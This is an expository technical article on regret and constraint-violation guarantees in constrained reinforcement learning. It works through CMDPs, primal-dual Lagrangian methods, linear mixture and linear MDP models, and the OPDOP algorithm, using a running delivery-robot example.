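# Regret and violation guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning with function approximation

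## Constrained decision problems and what regret and violation measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on a second quantity, such as energy, money or harm. For example, a car has to reach its destination quickly without leaving the road, and a bidding program has to win advertising slots without exhausting its budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the fine-tuning of language models among the applications, with helpfulness as the reward and harmful output as the quantity to limit. The agent starts without knowing how its environment works, so it has to try actions to see what they do, and some of them will earn less reward than possible or break the limit. Regret measures the lost reward,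 violation measures how far the agent exceeds the limit, and much of the theory consists of upper bounds on the two.

### The model

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. In its episodic version the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, T = HK steps in all. At step h it observes a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r_h(s,a) and a utility g_h(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). Every episode begins in the same state. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, for every step and state. Its value function gives the expected total reward from a given state and step to the end of the episode. V_r(π) denotes that value at the start of the episode, and V_g(π) is the corresponding expected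 total of utility. The problem is to

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ b,

where b is a threshold between 0 and H. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, write the problem in this form, with a utility that must be high enough. Many other papers use a cost that must be low enough. Setting the cost to 1 − g and the limit to H − b turns one version into the other.

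A delivery robot, for example, makes rounds of H = 20 steps. The state records its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board, and each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1. Each step uses at most one unit of energy, and the utility is the unused part of that unit. The robot may use at most 12 units per round on average, so it must save at least b = 8. Only two routes are worth considering. On the main road it delivers 10 parcels and saves 6 units, which is 2 too few. On the side streets it delivers 6 parcels and saves 10 units, 2 more than it needs to. The best policy is to choose either route with probability 1/2 at the first junction, so that the robot delivers 8 parcels and saves exactly 8 units on average.

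Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, as in the example above. The standard method for unconstrained problems, which works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action in each state, can therefore fail.

### Regret, signed violation and hard violation

Let π* be the best policy that meets the constraint, and πₖ the policy that the agent follows in episode k. Regret is the reward lost against π* over all episodes:

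Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ) ].

For the constraint there are two measures in use:

Signed violation(K) = Σₖ [ b − V_g(πₖ) ]

Hard violation(K) = Σₖ max{ 0, b − V_g(πₖ) }.

In the signed sum, an episode that beats the threshold contributes a negative term, which can cancel an earlier violation. Ding and colleagues report zero when the whole sum is negative. The hard sum, which several papers call strong violation, has no negative terms.

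Signed and hard violation can differ widely. If the robot takes the main road in every odd episode and the side streets in every even one, it alternately misses the threshold by 2 and beats it by 2. After an even number K of episodes the signed violation is 0, but the hard violation is K, because the robot misses by 2 in K/2 episodes. The regret is also 0, because the main road delivers 2 parcels more than π* and the side streets 2 fewer. By regret and signed violation the robot has learnt perfectly, yet it breaks its energy limit in every other episode and never improves. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern and therefore takes only the positive part of each term in the regret as well as in the violation.

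The right measure depends on whether rounds under the limit can make up for rounds over it. Signed violation is adequate for a limit on a monthly electricity bill, because low use in one round offsets high use in another. For crashes there is no such offset. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a collision by driving with excessive care the next day.

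A typical guarantee bounds these sums by a constant times √K, so the average per episode shrinks like 1/√K. A bound on hard violation, unlike one on signed violation, also limits how many episodes can miss the threshold by more than a given amount. For example, if the hard violation over 10,000 episodes is at most 1,000, then at most 1,000 of those episodes can have missed the threshold by more than 1.

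### The price of breaking the constraint

Most algorithms handle the constraint by putting a price on it. The Lagrangian is the function

L(π, Y) = V_r(π) + Y · ( V_g(π) − b ),

where the dual variable Y ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of missing utility. For a fixed Y the constraint disappears, and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r + Y·g. In the robot's case the main road scores 10 − 2Y and the side streets score 6 + 2Y. At a price of 0 the main road wins; at a price of 2 the side streets do. At Y = 1 both score 8, which is exactly what the best constrained policy earns. That match is an instance of strong duality: minimising over Y the best score available at that price gives the optimal value of the constrained problem.

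A primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy and the multiplier Y together. It improves the policy for the current Y, raises Y when the policy misses the threshold, and lowers Y when the policy beats it. In the example, the two routes tie at the correct value of Y, which is 1, so knowing Y is not enough to identify the coin toss as the right policy. If the robot always drives the better route for the current Y, it takes the main road until Y passes 1, switches to the side streets until Y falls below 1, and then switches back. Averaged over time, it drives each route half the time, as it should, but it follows the right policy in hardly any single episode. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellations in earlier guarantees to this oscillation, not to loose proofs.

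For the method to work the correct price must not be enormous, and the assumption that ensures this is the Slater condition. It requires some policy π̄ that meets the constraint with room to spare, V_g(π̄) ≥ b + γ for some γ > 0. The size of that room, γ, is the Slater constant. (Papers that define it as a property of the problem take the largest room that any policy achieves.) In the example π̄ is the side streets and γ = 2. The bound on the optimal price Y* takes one line. By strong duality, V_r(π*) is the largest value of L(π, Y*) over all policies, so it is at least L(π̄, Y*), which is at least V_r(π̄) + Y*γ. Rearranging gives

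Y* ≤ ( V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) ) / γ.

For the robot, this bound is (8 − 6)/2 = 1, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so H/γ is a looser bound.

Algorithms use this to cap the dual variable Y. Ding and colleagues set the cap at 2H/γ, so whoever runs the algorithm has to supply a value for γ in advance. If the limit is so tight that the safest policy barely meets it, γ is close to zero and the cap becomes very large. Müller and colleagues instead let the cap depend on the number of episodes, and their algorithm requires no advance information about the CMDP.

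### Where the limit applies

A guarantee also depends on what the limit applies to. Three forms of limit recur in the theory, and they are easy to confuse because all are called safety.

| Form of constraint | Condition | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total over all episodes | Σₖ V_g(πₖ) ≥ K·b | Average energy use over the whole learning period stays within budget |
| Expected total in every episode | V_g(πₖ) ≥ b for each k | The policy for each round stays within budget on average |
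| Per-step constraint | c_h(s,a) ≤ τ for each action taken | No single move draws more power than the motor tolerates |

Signed violation measures departures from the constraint on the total over all episodes, and hard violation measures departures from the constraint in every episode. For the per-step constraint, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) sums the positive excess max{0, c_h(s,a) − τ} over all steps of all episodes, so a step below the threshold cannot offset one above it. The paper defines an action as safe if its cost is at most τ and every state it may lead to also offers a safe action. Rolling onto a steep ramp, for example, is unsafe if every move on the ramp overloads the motor, even if rolling onto it has almost no cost.

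Even a constraint imposed in every episode limits only an expected value. A robot that tosses its coin every morning has V_g(πₖ) = 8 each day and a hard violation of 0, but on about half of all days it takes the main road and uses 14 units. If its battery holds only 12, it runs out of charge on those days. Wachi and colleagues list a stricter formulation, in which the total cost of an episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. Under that rule the robot has to take the side streets every time and delivers 2 fewer parcels a round. Anyone who wants a guarantee about individual runs should check for this formulation, because a bound on hard violation does not provide one.

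### What is possible when the states can be listed

If there are only S states and A actions, the agent can count how often each combination of state, action and step occurs and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts. Efroni and colleagues analysed four such algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in every episode and keep both hard violation and the positive part of the regret within Õ(√(S𝒩H⁴K)), where 𝒩 counts the transitions that have non-zero probability and Õ hides constants and logarithms. Solving these programs takes a lot of computation, and the larger one has on the order of S²AH variables. The other two algorithms use Lagrange multipliers and need less computation. They also achieve √K, but only for signed violation. It remained open whether a method with less computation could match the linear programs on hard violation. Müller and colleagues then proved a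 bound of order K^0.93, and Stradi and colleagues improved it to √K.

Later finite-state results trade reward for safety in different ways. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) holds the hard violation to Õ(1), which hardly grows with K, but its bound on positive-part regret rises to K^(5/6). An agent can guarantee zero violation from the first episode only if it starts with some knowledge of the constraint. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) therefore assumes that the agent already has a policy that meets the limit with a margin γ₀. It obtains regret Õ(√K/γ + 1/(γ₀γ)) and proves that no algorithm with the zero-violation guarantee can improve the dependence on K, γ and γ₀ by more than logarithmic factors.

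Many users care less about the damage during learning than about the policy at the end, and regret bounds answer that question too. Suppose the agent stores all its policies and afterwards draws one of them at random for each episode. The reward gap of this mixture is exactly Regret(K)/K, and its shortfall in utility is the signed violation divided by K. Cancellation does no harm here, because the mixture really does average over good and bad episodes. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, turn this into a count of episodes. To come within ε of the best reward while missing the limit by at most ε, the agent needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes. This matches the lower bound for problems with no constraint at all. If the final policy may not miss the limit by any amount, the number becomes Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²γ²)). (Liu and colleagues write ζ for γ, and their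 algorithm needs its value as an input.)

The extra factor H²/γ² arises because the algorithm aims for a stricter threshold, b + Δ, instead of b. Mixing the best policy with π̄, in proportion Δ/γ, meets this threshold and loses at most HΔ/γ in reward. Keeping this loss within ε/2 requires Δ to be at most γε/(2H). The learning error in the constraint, about √(SAH³K) over K episodes, must also be at most the accumulated margin KΔ. K must therefore be at least about SAH³/Δ², which equals 4SAH⁵/(ε²γ²) at the largest allowed Δ. The factor is not specific to this method. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved a matching lower bound for infinite-horizon discounted problems, which holds even for a learner with a simulator that can sample any state and action.

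With 1,000 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give 32 million episodes if small constraint violations are acceptable. If no violation is allowed and γ = 2, they give 3.2 billion. A fast simulator might be able to run 32 million episodes.

If the robot has a camera and each image counts as a state, even black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels give 2^100 states, about 10^30, and the formula for small misses then requires more than 10^34 episodes. Text gives even more states, since there are about 10^94 sequences of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A regret bound of √(SAH³K) is also uninformative at these sizes, because regret can never exceed HK and the bound is smaller than HK only when K is larger than SAH. For images or text, the finite-state guarantees are still true, but they rule out nothing that could happen in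 practice.

No algorithm can avoid this in general, because the lower bound SAH³/ε² holds for the worst environment with S states, where learning about one state gives the agent no information about the others. A better guarantee requires assuming that states resemble one another in some usable way, for instance that transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. Under a linear assumption of this sort, Ding and colleagues bound both regret and signed violation by Õ(dH^2.5·√T). This bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite.

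## Choosing a linear model of the environment

When there are too many states to list, the designer must first decide how the states resemble one another. The theory of constrained reinforcement learning mostly uses two linear assumptions, and under either one the number of features d replaces the number of states in the bounds. In a linear mixture MDP, the designer knows several possible models of the dynamics, and the agent learns how to weight them. In a linear MDP, the designer knows d features of every state-action pair, and the agent learns how each feature affects what happens next.

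### Known dynamics, unknown weights

A linear mixture MDP has transition probabilities of the form

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨ψ(s,a,s′), θ_h⟩,

where the angle brackets mean that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. The designer supplies the d transition features ψ(s,a,s′), and the weight vector θ_h is unknown. In the constrained version of Ding and colleagues, reward and utility are also linear, in a second set of known features φ(s,a). A utility that the designer can write down exactly fits this easily, because it can itself serve as one of the features.

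The simplest instance is a weighted average of simulators. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies this as a way to use several inaccurate simulators together. Suppose a delivery robot works on a map of one million cells and has two simulators. In the first, for icy streets, a move to the next cell succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. In the second, for dry streets, the move succeeds with probability 0.8. If the real town behaves like the first with weight 0.3 and the second with weight 0.7, a move succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74. The features of a successful move are (0.6, 0.8), those of a failed one are (0.4, 0.2), and θ = (0.3, 0.7). Here d = 2, regardless of the number of cells on the map.

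A single pair of weights is too crude if the hills are icy and the valleys dry. Modi and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on known features of the state and action, so that two simulators and three districts give six unknown numbers. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives another example of a linear model, a queueing network with unknown arrival and processing rates, where the transition probabilities over a short interval are almost linear in those rates.

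The definition also limits the length of the vectors, since otherwise one could shrink the features and inflate the weights without changing the model. Let V be any function of the next state with values between 0 and H, and let ψ_V(s,a) be the sum of ψ(s,a,s′)V(s′) over all next states s′. Ding and colleagues require θ_h to have length at most √d and ψ_V(s,a) to have length at most √d·H. The robot's blend satisfies both limits, with lengths of 0.76 and at most √2·H. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (Wu, Zhou and Gu, 2022) calls a model B-bounded if θ has length at most B and ψ_V has length at most 1 whenever V lies between 0 and 1. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses the same convention for constrained problems, where B adds directly to the width of the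 confidence intervals.

The expected value of the next state is ⟨ψ_V(s,a), θ_h⟩. The agent can compute ψ_V, so only θ_h is unknown.

### Known features, unknown consequences

A linear MDP factors the transition probabilities differently:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_{r,h}⟩.

In a constrained problem, g_h is also linear in φ. The designer knows φ(s,a) but not the vector μ_h(s′) for any next state s′, so the model may have infinitely many unknown parameters even though d is finite.

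For example, a robot might finish each round at one of three depots and pick up an order there. Let φ_i(s,a) be the known probability that taking route a from state s ends at depot i, and let μ_i be the unknown distribution of orders at that depot. Then d = 3, regardless of the number of possible orders. This assumes that, given the depot, the next state does not depend on the previous state and action.

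Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that φ(s,a) has length at most 1, and that θ_{r,h} and μ_h(S), the sum of μ_h over all states, each have length at most √d. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) notes that their proof needs a stronger condition on μ_h. The proof uses the bound √d·H on the length of the sum of V(s′)μ_h(s′) over all states s′, for every V with values between 0 and H. The bound on μ_h(S) doesn't guarantee this, because entries of μ_h may be negative and cancel in the total. For example, if a component of μ_h is +100 on one state, −100 on another and 0 elsewhere, its total is 0, but the same component of the sum weighted by V is 100H when V is H on the first state and 0 on the second. The stronger condition is therefore the one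 to check.

In a linear MDP, for any function V of the next state, the reward plus the expected next value equals ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩, where w is θ_{r,h} plus the sum of V(s′)μ_h(s′). The action values of every policy are therefore linear in φ, and d numbers per step describe them completely. Modi and colleagues point out that this linearity does not hold for general mixtures. Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose the state space is finite and every state has two actions with different features. If, under every policy, adding the reward to the expected next value of a linear function always gives another linear function, then the transitions must be linear in φ.

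### Tables, and why neither model contains the other

Both models can represent any finite tabular MDP. For the linear MDP, φ(s,a) has one entry per state-action pair, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 elsewhere, so d = SA. For the mixture, ψ has one entry per triple (s,a,s′) and θ lists all the transition probabilities, so d = S²A. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the linear MDP has 4,000 features and the mixture has 4 million. Neither encoding is a good way to learn a tabular MDP. Ding and colleagues' general bound grows with S²A in this case, but their bound for estimating the transition probabilities by counting grows with S√A, which is 2,000 times smaller here.

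Outside the tabular setting, neither model contains the other. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) gives an example in each direction. The depot problem, like the first example, is a linear MDP but not a linear mixture, because the distributions μ_i can be anything and no finite list of transition features fixed in advance covers all the possibilities. In the second example, the state is a real number, and component i of the mixture moves it by i and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation |a|, where a is the action. With unknown weights on the components this is a linear mixture, but it is not a linear MDP, because the Gaussian density does not split into a factor for (s,a) and a factor for s′.

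The gap can be very large in ordinary problems. *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* (Lee and Oh, 2024) proves that a linear MDP needs d ≥ ⌊S/U⌋, where U is the largest number of states reachable in one step from any state-action pair. To see why, we can choose state-action pairs one at a time, each able to reach a state that none of the earlier pairs can reach. Each pair reaches at most U states, so we can choose at least S/U pairs. Their transition distributions are linearly independent, because each gives positive probability to a state that all the earlier ones miss. In a linear MDP, all transition distributions are combinations of the same d measures, so d is at least S/U.

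On the robot's map, each move has two possible outcomes. Modeling the problem as a mixture of simulators takes 2 features, while modeling it as a linear MDP takes at least 500,000. Lee and Oh give Go as an extreme case. The full-size board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, each with only a few hundred successors, so d would be more than 10^167. If U is finite and the state space is infinite, d is also infinite. The published regret bounds for linear MDPs are correct and do not contain S explicitly, but in problems like these they still depend on S because d grows with S.

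### Estimating values and adding a bonus

Learning in both models reduces to predicting the value of the next state from a vector x with d entries, where x = ψ_V(s,a) for the mixture and x = φ(s,a) for the linear MDP. After each step, the agent sees the next state s′ and records y = V(s′), where V is an estimate of the value function. If V does not depend on s′, then y is a linear function of x plus noise that averages to zero.

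Ridge regression picks the weights θ̂ that minimise the sum of squared errors (y − ⟨x,θ⟩)² plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², usually with λ = 1. The solution is

Λ = λI + Σ x xᵀ,  θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ x y,

where the sums run over past observations. Ayoub and colleagues call this value-targeted regression in the mixture case. It fits the model only to what matters for the task: two next states with the same value are interchangeable, so the agent spends no data on telling them apart.

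The matrix Λ counts data by direction. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) as the effective number of past observations in direction x, and for a table it is exactly the visit count plus λ. Accuracy improves with the square root of the count, so the uncertainty of a prediction is

β‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹} = β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x),

where β is large enough for the true value to lie within this distance with high probability. The algorithm adds this quantity, the optimism bonus, to its prediction, so that actions with little data look attractive and the agent tries them.

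Suppose the robot attempts a move and the value estimate is 1 for the cell ahead and 0 for the current one. Then x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With λ = 1 and no data, θ̂ = (0, 0) and the bonus is β. The move succeeds, so y = 1. The update gives Λ = I + xxᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and θ̂ = (0.3, 0.4). The predicted value of the same move rises from 0 to 0.5, and its bonus falls from β to β/√2, about 0.71β.

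After 100 such attempts with 74 successes, θ̂ = (0.44, 0.59). The prediction for this move is 0.73, close to the true 0.74, and the bonus is 0.10β. The weights are still far from the true (0.3, 0.7) because the robot has data in only one direction. This error matters on a steep ramp that the robot always climbs in the dry simulator and never in the icy one. If the top is worth 1 and the bottom 0, the ramp has x = (0, 1). The prediction is 0.59 where the truth is 0.7, but the bonus is 0.61β, six times as large as for the familiar move. Trying the ramp is also more informative than repeating the familiar move, because the ramp's success rate equals the second weight.

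Ayoub and colleagues tested in experiments whether optimistic exploration is needed. When they replaced optimism with occasional random actions, value-targeted regression did worse than the usual way of fitting a transition model. In the constrained setting, Ding and colleagues also add the optimism bonus to the utility estimates. This makes untested behaviour look safer than the data justify, and their violation bound has to account for the difference.

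### Why the bonuses add up to little

A regret bound follows if the total of the bonuses stays small. Without a constraint, the optimistic estimate is at least the best achievable value, so the regret in an episode is at most the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its own policy. That amount is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses in that episode.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds this sum. If each x_k has length at most 1, λ ≥ 1, and Λ_k holds the data from before episode k, then for each step h

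Σₖ xₖᵀ Λₖ⁻¹ xₖ ≤ 2d·log(1 + K/λ).

The proof tracks the determinant of Λ, which grows as data accumulates in any direction. Adding x multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀΛ⁻¹x. For z between 0 and 1, z is at most 2·log(1 + z), so the sum of the xᵀΛ⁻¹x terms is at most twice the logarithm of the factor by which the determinant grows. The determinant starts at λ^d and cannot exceed (λ + K)^d, so the sum is at most 2d·log(1 + K/λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses then sum to at most β√(2dK·log(1 + K/λ)) for each step of the episode.

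For d = 2, λ = 1 and K = 10,000, the bound is 607β, compared with 10,000β if the bonus never shrank. If the robot always makes the same move, the actual sum is about 199β. The lemma holds for any sequence of vectors, including one chosen by an adversary, because the agent can be uncertain in only d directions.

### Covering numbers and the width of the bonus

The two models differ in how large β has to be. The mixture model pairs each observation with the value estimate the agent held at the time. The estimate V_τ from episode τ was fixed before the next state s′ appeared, so the error in y = V_τ(s′) averages to zero, and a standard concentration inequality gives β of order √d·H. Old targets remain useful because θ_h does not depend on V, so each pair (ψ_V, V(s′)) gives an equation for the same weights.

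In a linear MDP, the weights depend on V because they contain the sum of V(s′)μ_h(s′) over next states s′. Targets computed with an earlier V estimate the weights for that V, so the algorithm of Jin and colleagues recomputes all targets in every episode with its newest V. But the newest V is computed from the same data, including the next states at which the algorithm now evaluates it. The errors therefore need not average to zero, and the standard concentration inequality does not apply.

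Jin and colleagues solve this by proving the error bound for all value functions that the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many, so they choose a finite set such that every possible value function lies within ε of a member. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number. Their value functions depend on a weight vector with d entries and a d × d matrix from the bonus, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order d². This logarithm adds to the squared width of the confidence interval, which raises β from order √d·H to order dH. With d = 100, the bonus is ten times as large, and the agent needs a hundred times as much data in a direction to shrink it to the same size.

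In exchange, the algorithm only has to predict expected values for functions in this one class. It does not have to learn the transition probabilities, which would be impossible from finite data because μ_h can have infinitely many unknown entries.

Constraints make it harder to keep the class small. The primal-dual algorithm of Ding and colleagues mixes a little of the uniform policy into the current one in every episode, which adds parameters each time. According to *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026), the logarithm of the covering number is about d² for greedy or soft-max policies and about n²d² after n mixing steps, so a hundred steps multiply it by 10,000. Yu and colleagues use linear mixture models and need no covering argument, so they can mix in every episode without this growth.

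### Which assumption to make

A practical first question is how many different states can follow an action. If only a few can, as in navigation, board games or control with little noise, a linear MDP with exact features has almost as many features as the table has rows, so a mixture is the better candidate. If an action can lead to very many states, but only through a few categories such as the three depots, a linear MDP is natural, and the designer does not have to describe the next states.

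The mixture model requires correct transition features to be known in advance. Modi and colleagues note that without known base models the problem is as hard as learning an arbitrary environment, even if there is only one base model. The algorithm also has to compute ψ_V(s,a), a sum over all next states, for each action it considers. On the robot's map that sum has two terms. For camera images it would have more terms than a computer could add, and Ding and colleagues suggest approximating it by random sampling. If the base models are simulators, this means running each one several times from (s,a) and averaging V over the outcomes. A linear MDP avoids the sum because the regression uses V only at next states that occurred.

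Both models must also produce valid probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each state and action. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation* (2024) calls this requirement restrictive and hard to satisfy in practice, and instead passes the linear score through a multinomial logit function, which always returns valid probabilities. A blend of simulators also gives valid probabilities if its weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Estimated weights may not meet this condition. For example, the weights (0.44, 0.59) above sum to 1.03. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict planning to weights that give a valid model.

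Real systems satisfy either assumption only approximately. For the mixture, Modi and colleagues obtain a penalty proportional to the distance between the true environment and the best blend. For the linear MDP, Jin and colleagues show that if transitions and rewards are within ζ of linear, the regret bound for their unconstrained algorithm grows by about ζdHT. Since regret never exceeds T, the bound is informative only if ζ is below 1/(dH). With 100 features and 20 steps per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 in every state, including those the agent rarely visits.

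## Learning with a linear mixture model: the optimistic primal-dual algorithm

OPDOP (optimistic primal-dual proximal policy optimisation), by Ding and colleagues, was the first algorithm with proven bounds on regret and violation in a linear mixture CMDP. It builds on proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for training neural-network policies that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Earlier Lagrangian methods fixed the Lagrange multiplier Y, ran a complete reinforcement learning algorithm to find a near-optimal policy for that value, adjusted Y and started again. OPDOP instead changes both the policy and Y a little after every episode.

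OPDOP takes as input the features ψ and φ, the threshold b, the number of episodes K and a value for the Slater constant γ. Underestimating γ weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it, because a policy that exceeds the threshold by 2 also exceeds it by 1.

### One episode, step by step

OPDOP starts with a dual variable of zero and a policy that is uniform over actions. Each episode then has five steps.

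1. Mixing. The agent takes the previous policy with weight 1 − 1/K and adds the uniform policy with weight 1/K.
2. Reweighting. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α(Q_r + Y·Q_g)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here Q_r and Q_g are the latest estimates of the total reward and utility that will follow the action, and α is a step size.
3. Acting. It plays the new policy for H steps and records the states, actions, rewards and utilities.
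4. Pricing. It replaces Y by Y + η(b − V̂_g), where V̂_g is the previous estimate of the policy's utility and η is a second step size. If the result falls below 0 or rises above 2H/γ, the agent moves it back to the nearer limit.
5. Evaluation. Working backwards from the last step, it computes fresh estimates Q_r and Q_g for the policy it has just played.

The proof uses an equivalent description of the reweighting, in which the new policy maximises the expected score Q_r + Y·Q_g minus 1/α times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the mixed policy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a small α keeps the new policy close to the mixed one.

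At the delivery robot's first junction, the main road has Q_r = 10 and Q_g = 6, and the side streets have Q_r = 6 and Q_g = 10. Suppose the estimates are exact, Y = 0 and α = 0.1. The update multiplies the odds of taking the main road by exp(0.1 × 4), about 1.5, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The policy now saves 7.6 units of energy on average, 0.4 less than required, so Y increases by 0.4η. At Y = 1, Q_r + Y Q_g is 16 for both routes and the odds stop changing. Above 1, the odds shift back towards the side streets. The theory prescribes much smaller steps. For H = 20, two actions and K = 10,000, α is about 0.00002, and the odds change by less than 0.01% per episode.

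The evaluation step uses the ridge regression and optimism bonus from the previous section. For each step h, the agent fits the reward and utility on φ, because it observes them only for the actions it takes, and fits the next-state values of both on ψ_V. It adds a bonus to every fit and clips the total to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most the agent can still collect. It computes a state's value by averaging over actions with the policy's probabilities, because OPDOP has to evaluate the policy it is following. An algorithm that plans for the best action would take the maximum instead.

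### The guarantee

Ding and colleagues set λ = 1, η = 1/√K and a bonus width β of order H√d, up to logarithms. Under the Slater condition, and with probability at least 1 − δ, both regret and signed violation are then at most

C · dH^2.5 · √T · log(dT/δ).

The theorem also assumes that log A is at most of order d², up to logarithms, which even very large action sets satisfy.

The step size in the reweighting must be α = √(log A)/(H²√K). The theorem statement in the 2020 text has K in place of √K, but its supporting lemmas have √K. The regret bound contains the term H·log A/α, which is H³√(K·log A) with the correct α. With the misprinted α, it is H³K√(log A), which is more than HK, the largest regret possible.

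### Why the regret stays small

Let V̂_r(πₖ) and V̂_g(πₖ) be the optimistic estimates for the policy of episode k. Adding and subtracting V̂_r(πₖ) splits the regret:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V_r(π*) − V̂_r(πₖ) ] + Σₖ [ V̂_r(πₖ) − V_r(πₖ) ].

The sum of V̂_r(πₖ) − V_r(πₖ) is the total amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its policies. These errors arise in states that the agent visits, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds their sum. With β of order H√d, the bonuses add up to about H√d·√(dK) for each of the H steps, or dH²√K in total. Randomness in which states the agent visits adds only about H^1.5·√K.

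The sum of V_r(π*) − V̂_r(πₖ) is harder to bound because it involves the best policy. Ding and colleagues expand it along the path that π* would take. Each state on that path contributes an advantage and a prediction error. The advantage is how much better the actions of π* are than those of πₖ according to the current estimates. The prediction error is the true reward plus the expected value estimate at the next state, minus Q_r. The agent may never have visited these states, so the elliptical potential lemma does not apply, and the proof relies on optimism instead. With high probability, the bonuses make the prediction error zero or negative for all states and actions at once, so it cannot add to the regret. Without the bonuses, an estimate that is too low for a good route might never be corrected, because the agent would avoid the route and collect no data on it.

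That leaves the advantage. The reweighting step improves the policy for reward plus Y times utility, so the proof controls only the combined advantage:

Σₖ [ V_r(π*) − V̂_r(πₖ) ] + Σₖ Yₖ · [ V_g(π*) − V̂_g(πₖ) ] ≤ H·log A/α + α(1 + Y_max)²H³K/2,

where Y_max is the cap on the price, and the formula leaves out small terms from the mixing. This is a mirror-descent argument. Consider the KL divergence between π* and the current policy. Each update reduces it by about α times the lead of π* in combined score, apart from an error of order α² that arises because the step is not infinitely small. For each of the H steps, the divergence starts at no more than log A and can never become negative. The total lead of π* is therefore limited by the starting distance divided by α, plus the accumulated errors. The errors grow with the square of the largest possible score, which is H(1 + Y_max).

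To isolate the reward, the proof has to show that the price term is not very negative. It would be if the agent built up a large surplus of utility while the price was high. The price update prevents this. A surplus lowers Y² by about 2ηY times the surplus, and Y² starts at zero and cannot go below it. Summing over episodes, and using the fact that π* meets the threshold, gives

Σₖ Yₖ · [ V̂_g(πₖ) − V_g(π*) ] ≤ ηH²K/2 = H²√K/2,

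which completes the regret bound.

### From the combined bound to the violation

The same calculation works with any constant price Y between 0 and Y_max. After replacing the estimates by true values, at the cost of more bonus terms, it gives

Σₖ [ V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ) ] + Y · Σₖ [ b − V_g(πₖ) ] ≤ B,

where B grows like √K. If the signed violation is positive, the proof sets Y = Y_max. This does not yet bound the violation, because the reward sum can be negative. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than π*, and the extra reward could offset a large violation.

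Strong duality limits that extra reward. No policy scores more than V_r(π*) at the optimal price Y*, so a policy that misses the threshold by Δ can earn at most Y*·Δ more than π*. For the robot, Y* = 1, and the main road misses by 2 and earns exactly 2 more. Now let Δ be the average miss over all K episodes. The reward sum is at least −K·Y*·Δ, so

(Y_max − Y*) · K · Δ ≤ B.

If Y_max is at least 2Y*, the signed violation KΔ is at most 2B/Y_max. The proof treats the K policies as one average policy, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones and the result does not bound hard violation.

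This step also determines the cap Y_max. Y* can be close to H/γ, so the cap must be 2H/γ, as in the main text of Ding and colleagues. Their appendix sets it to H/γ, and Yu and colleagues, who later improved the method, quote it as 2/γ. With H/γ or 2/γ, Y_max − Y* could be zero or negative, and the bound would fail.

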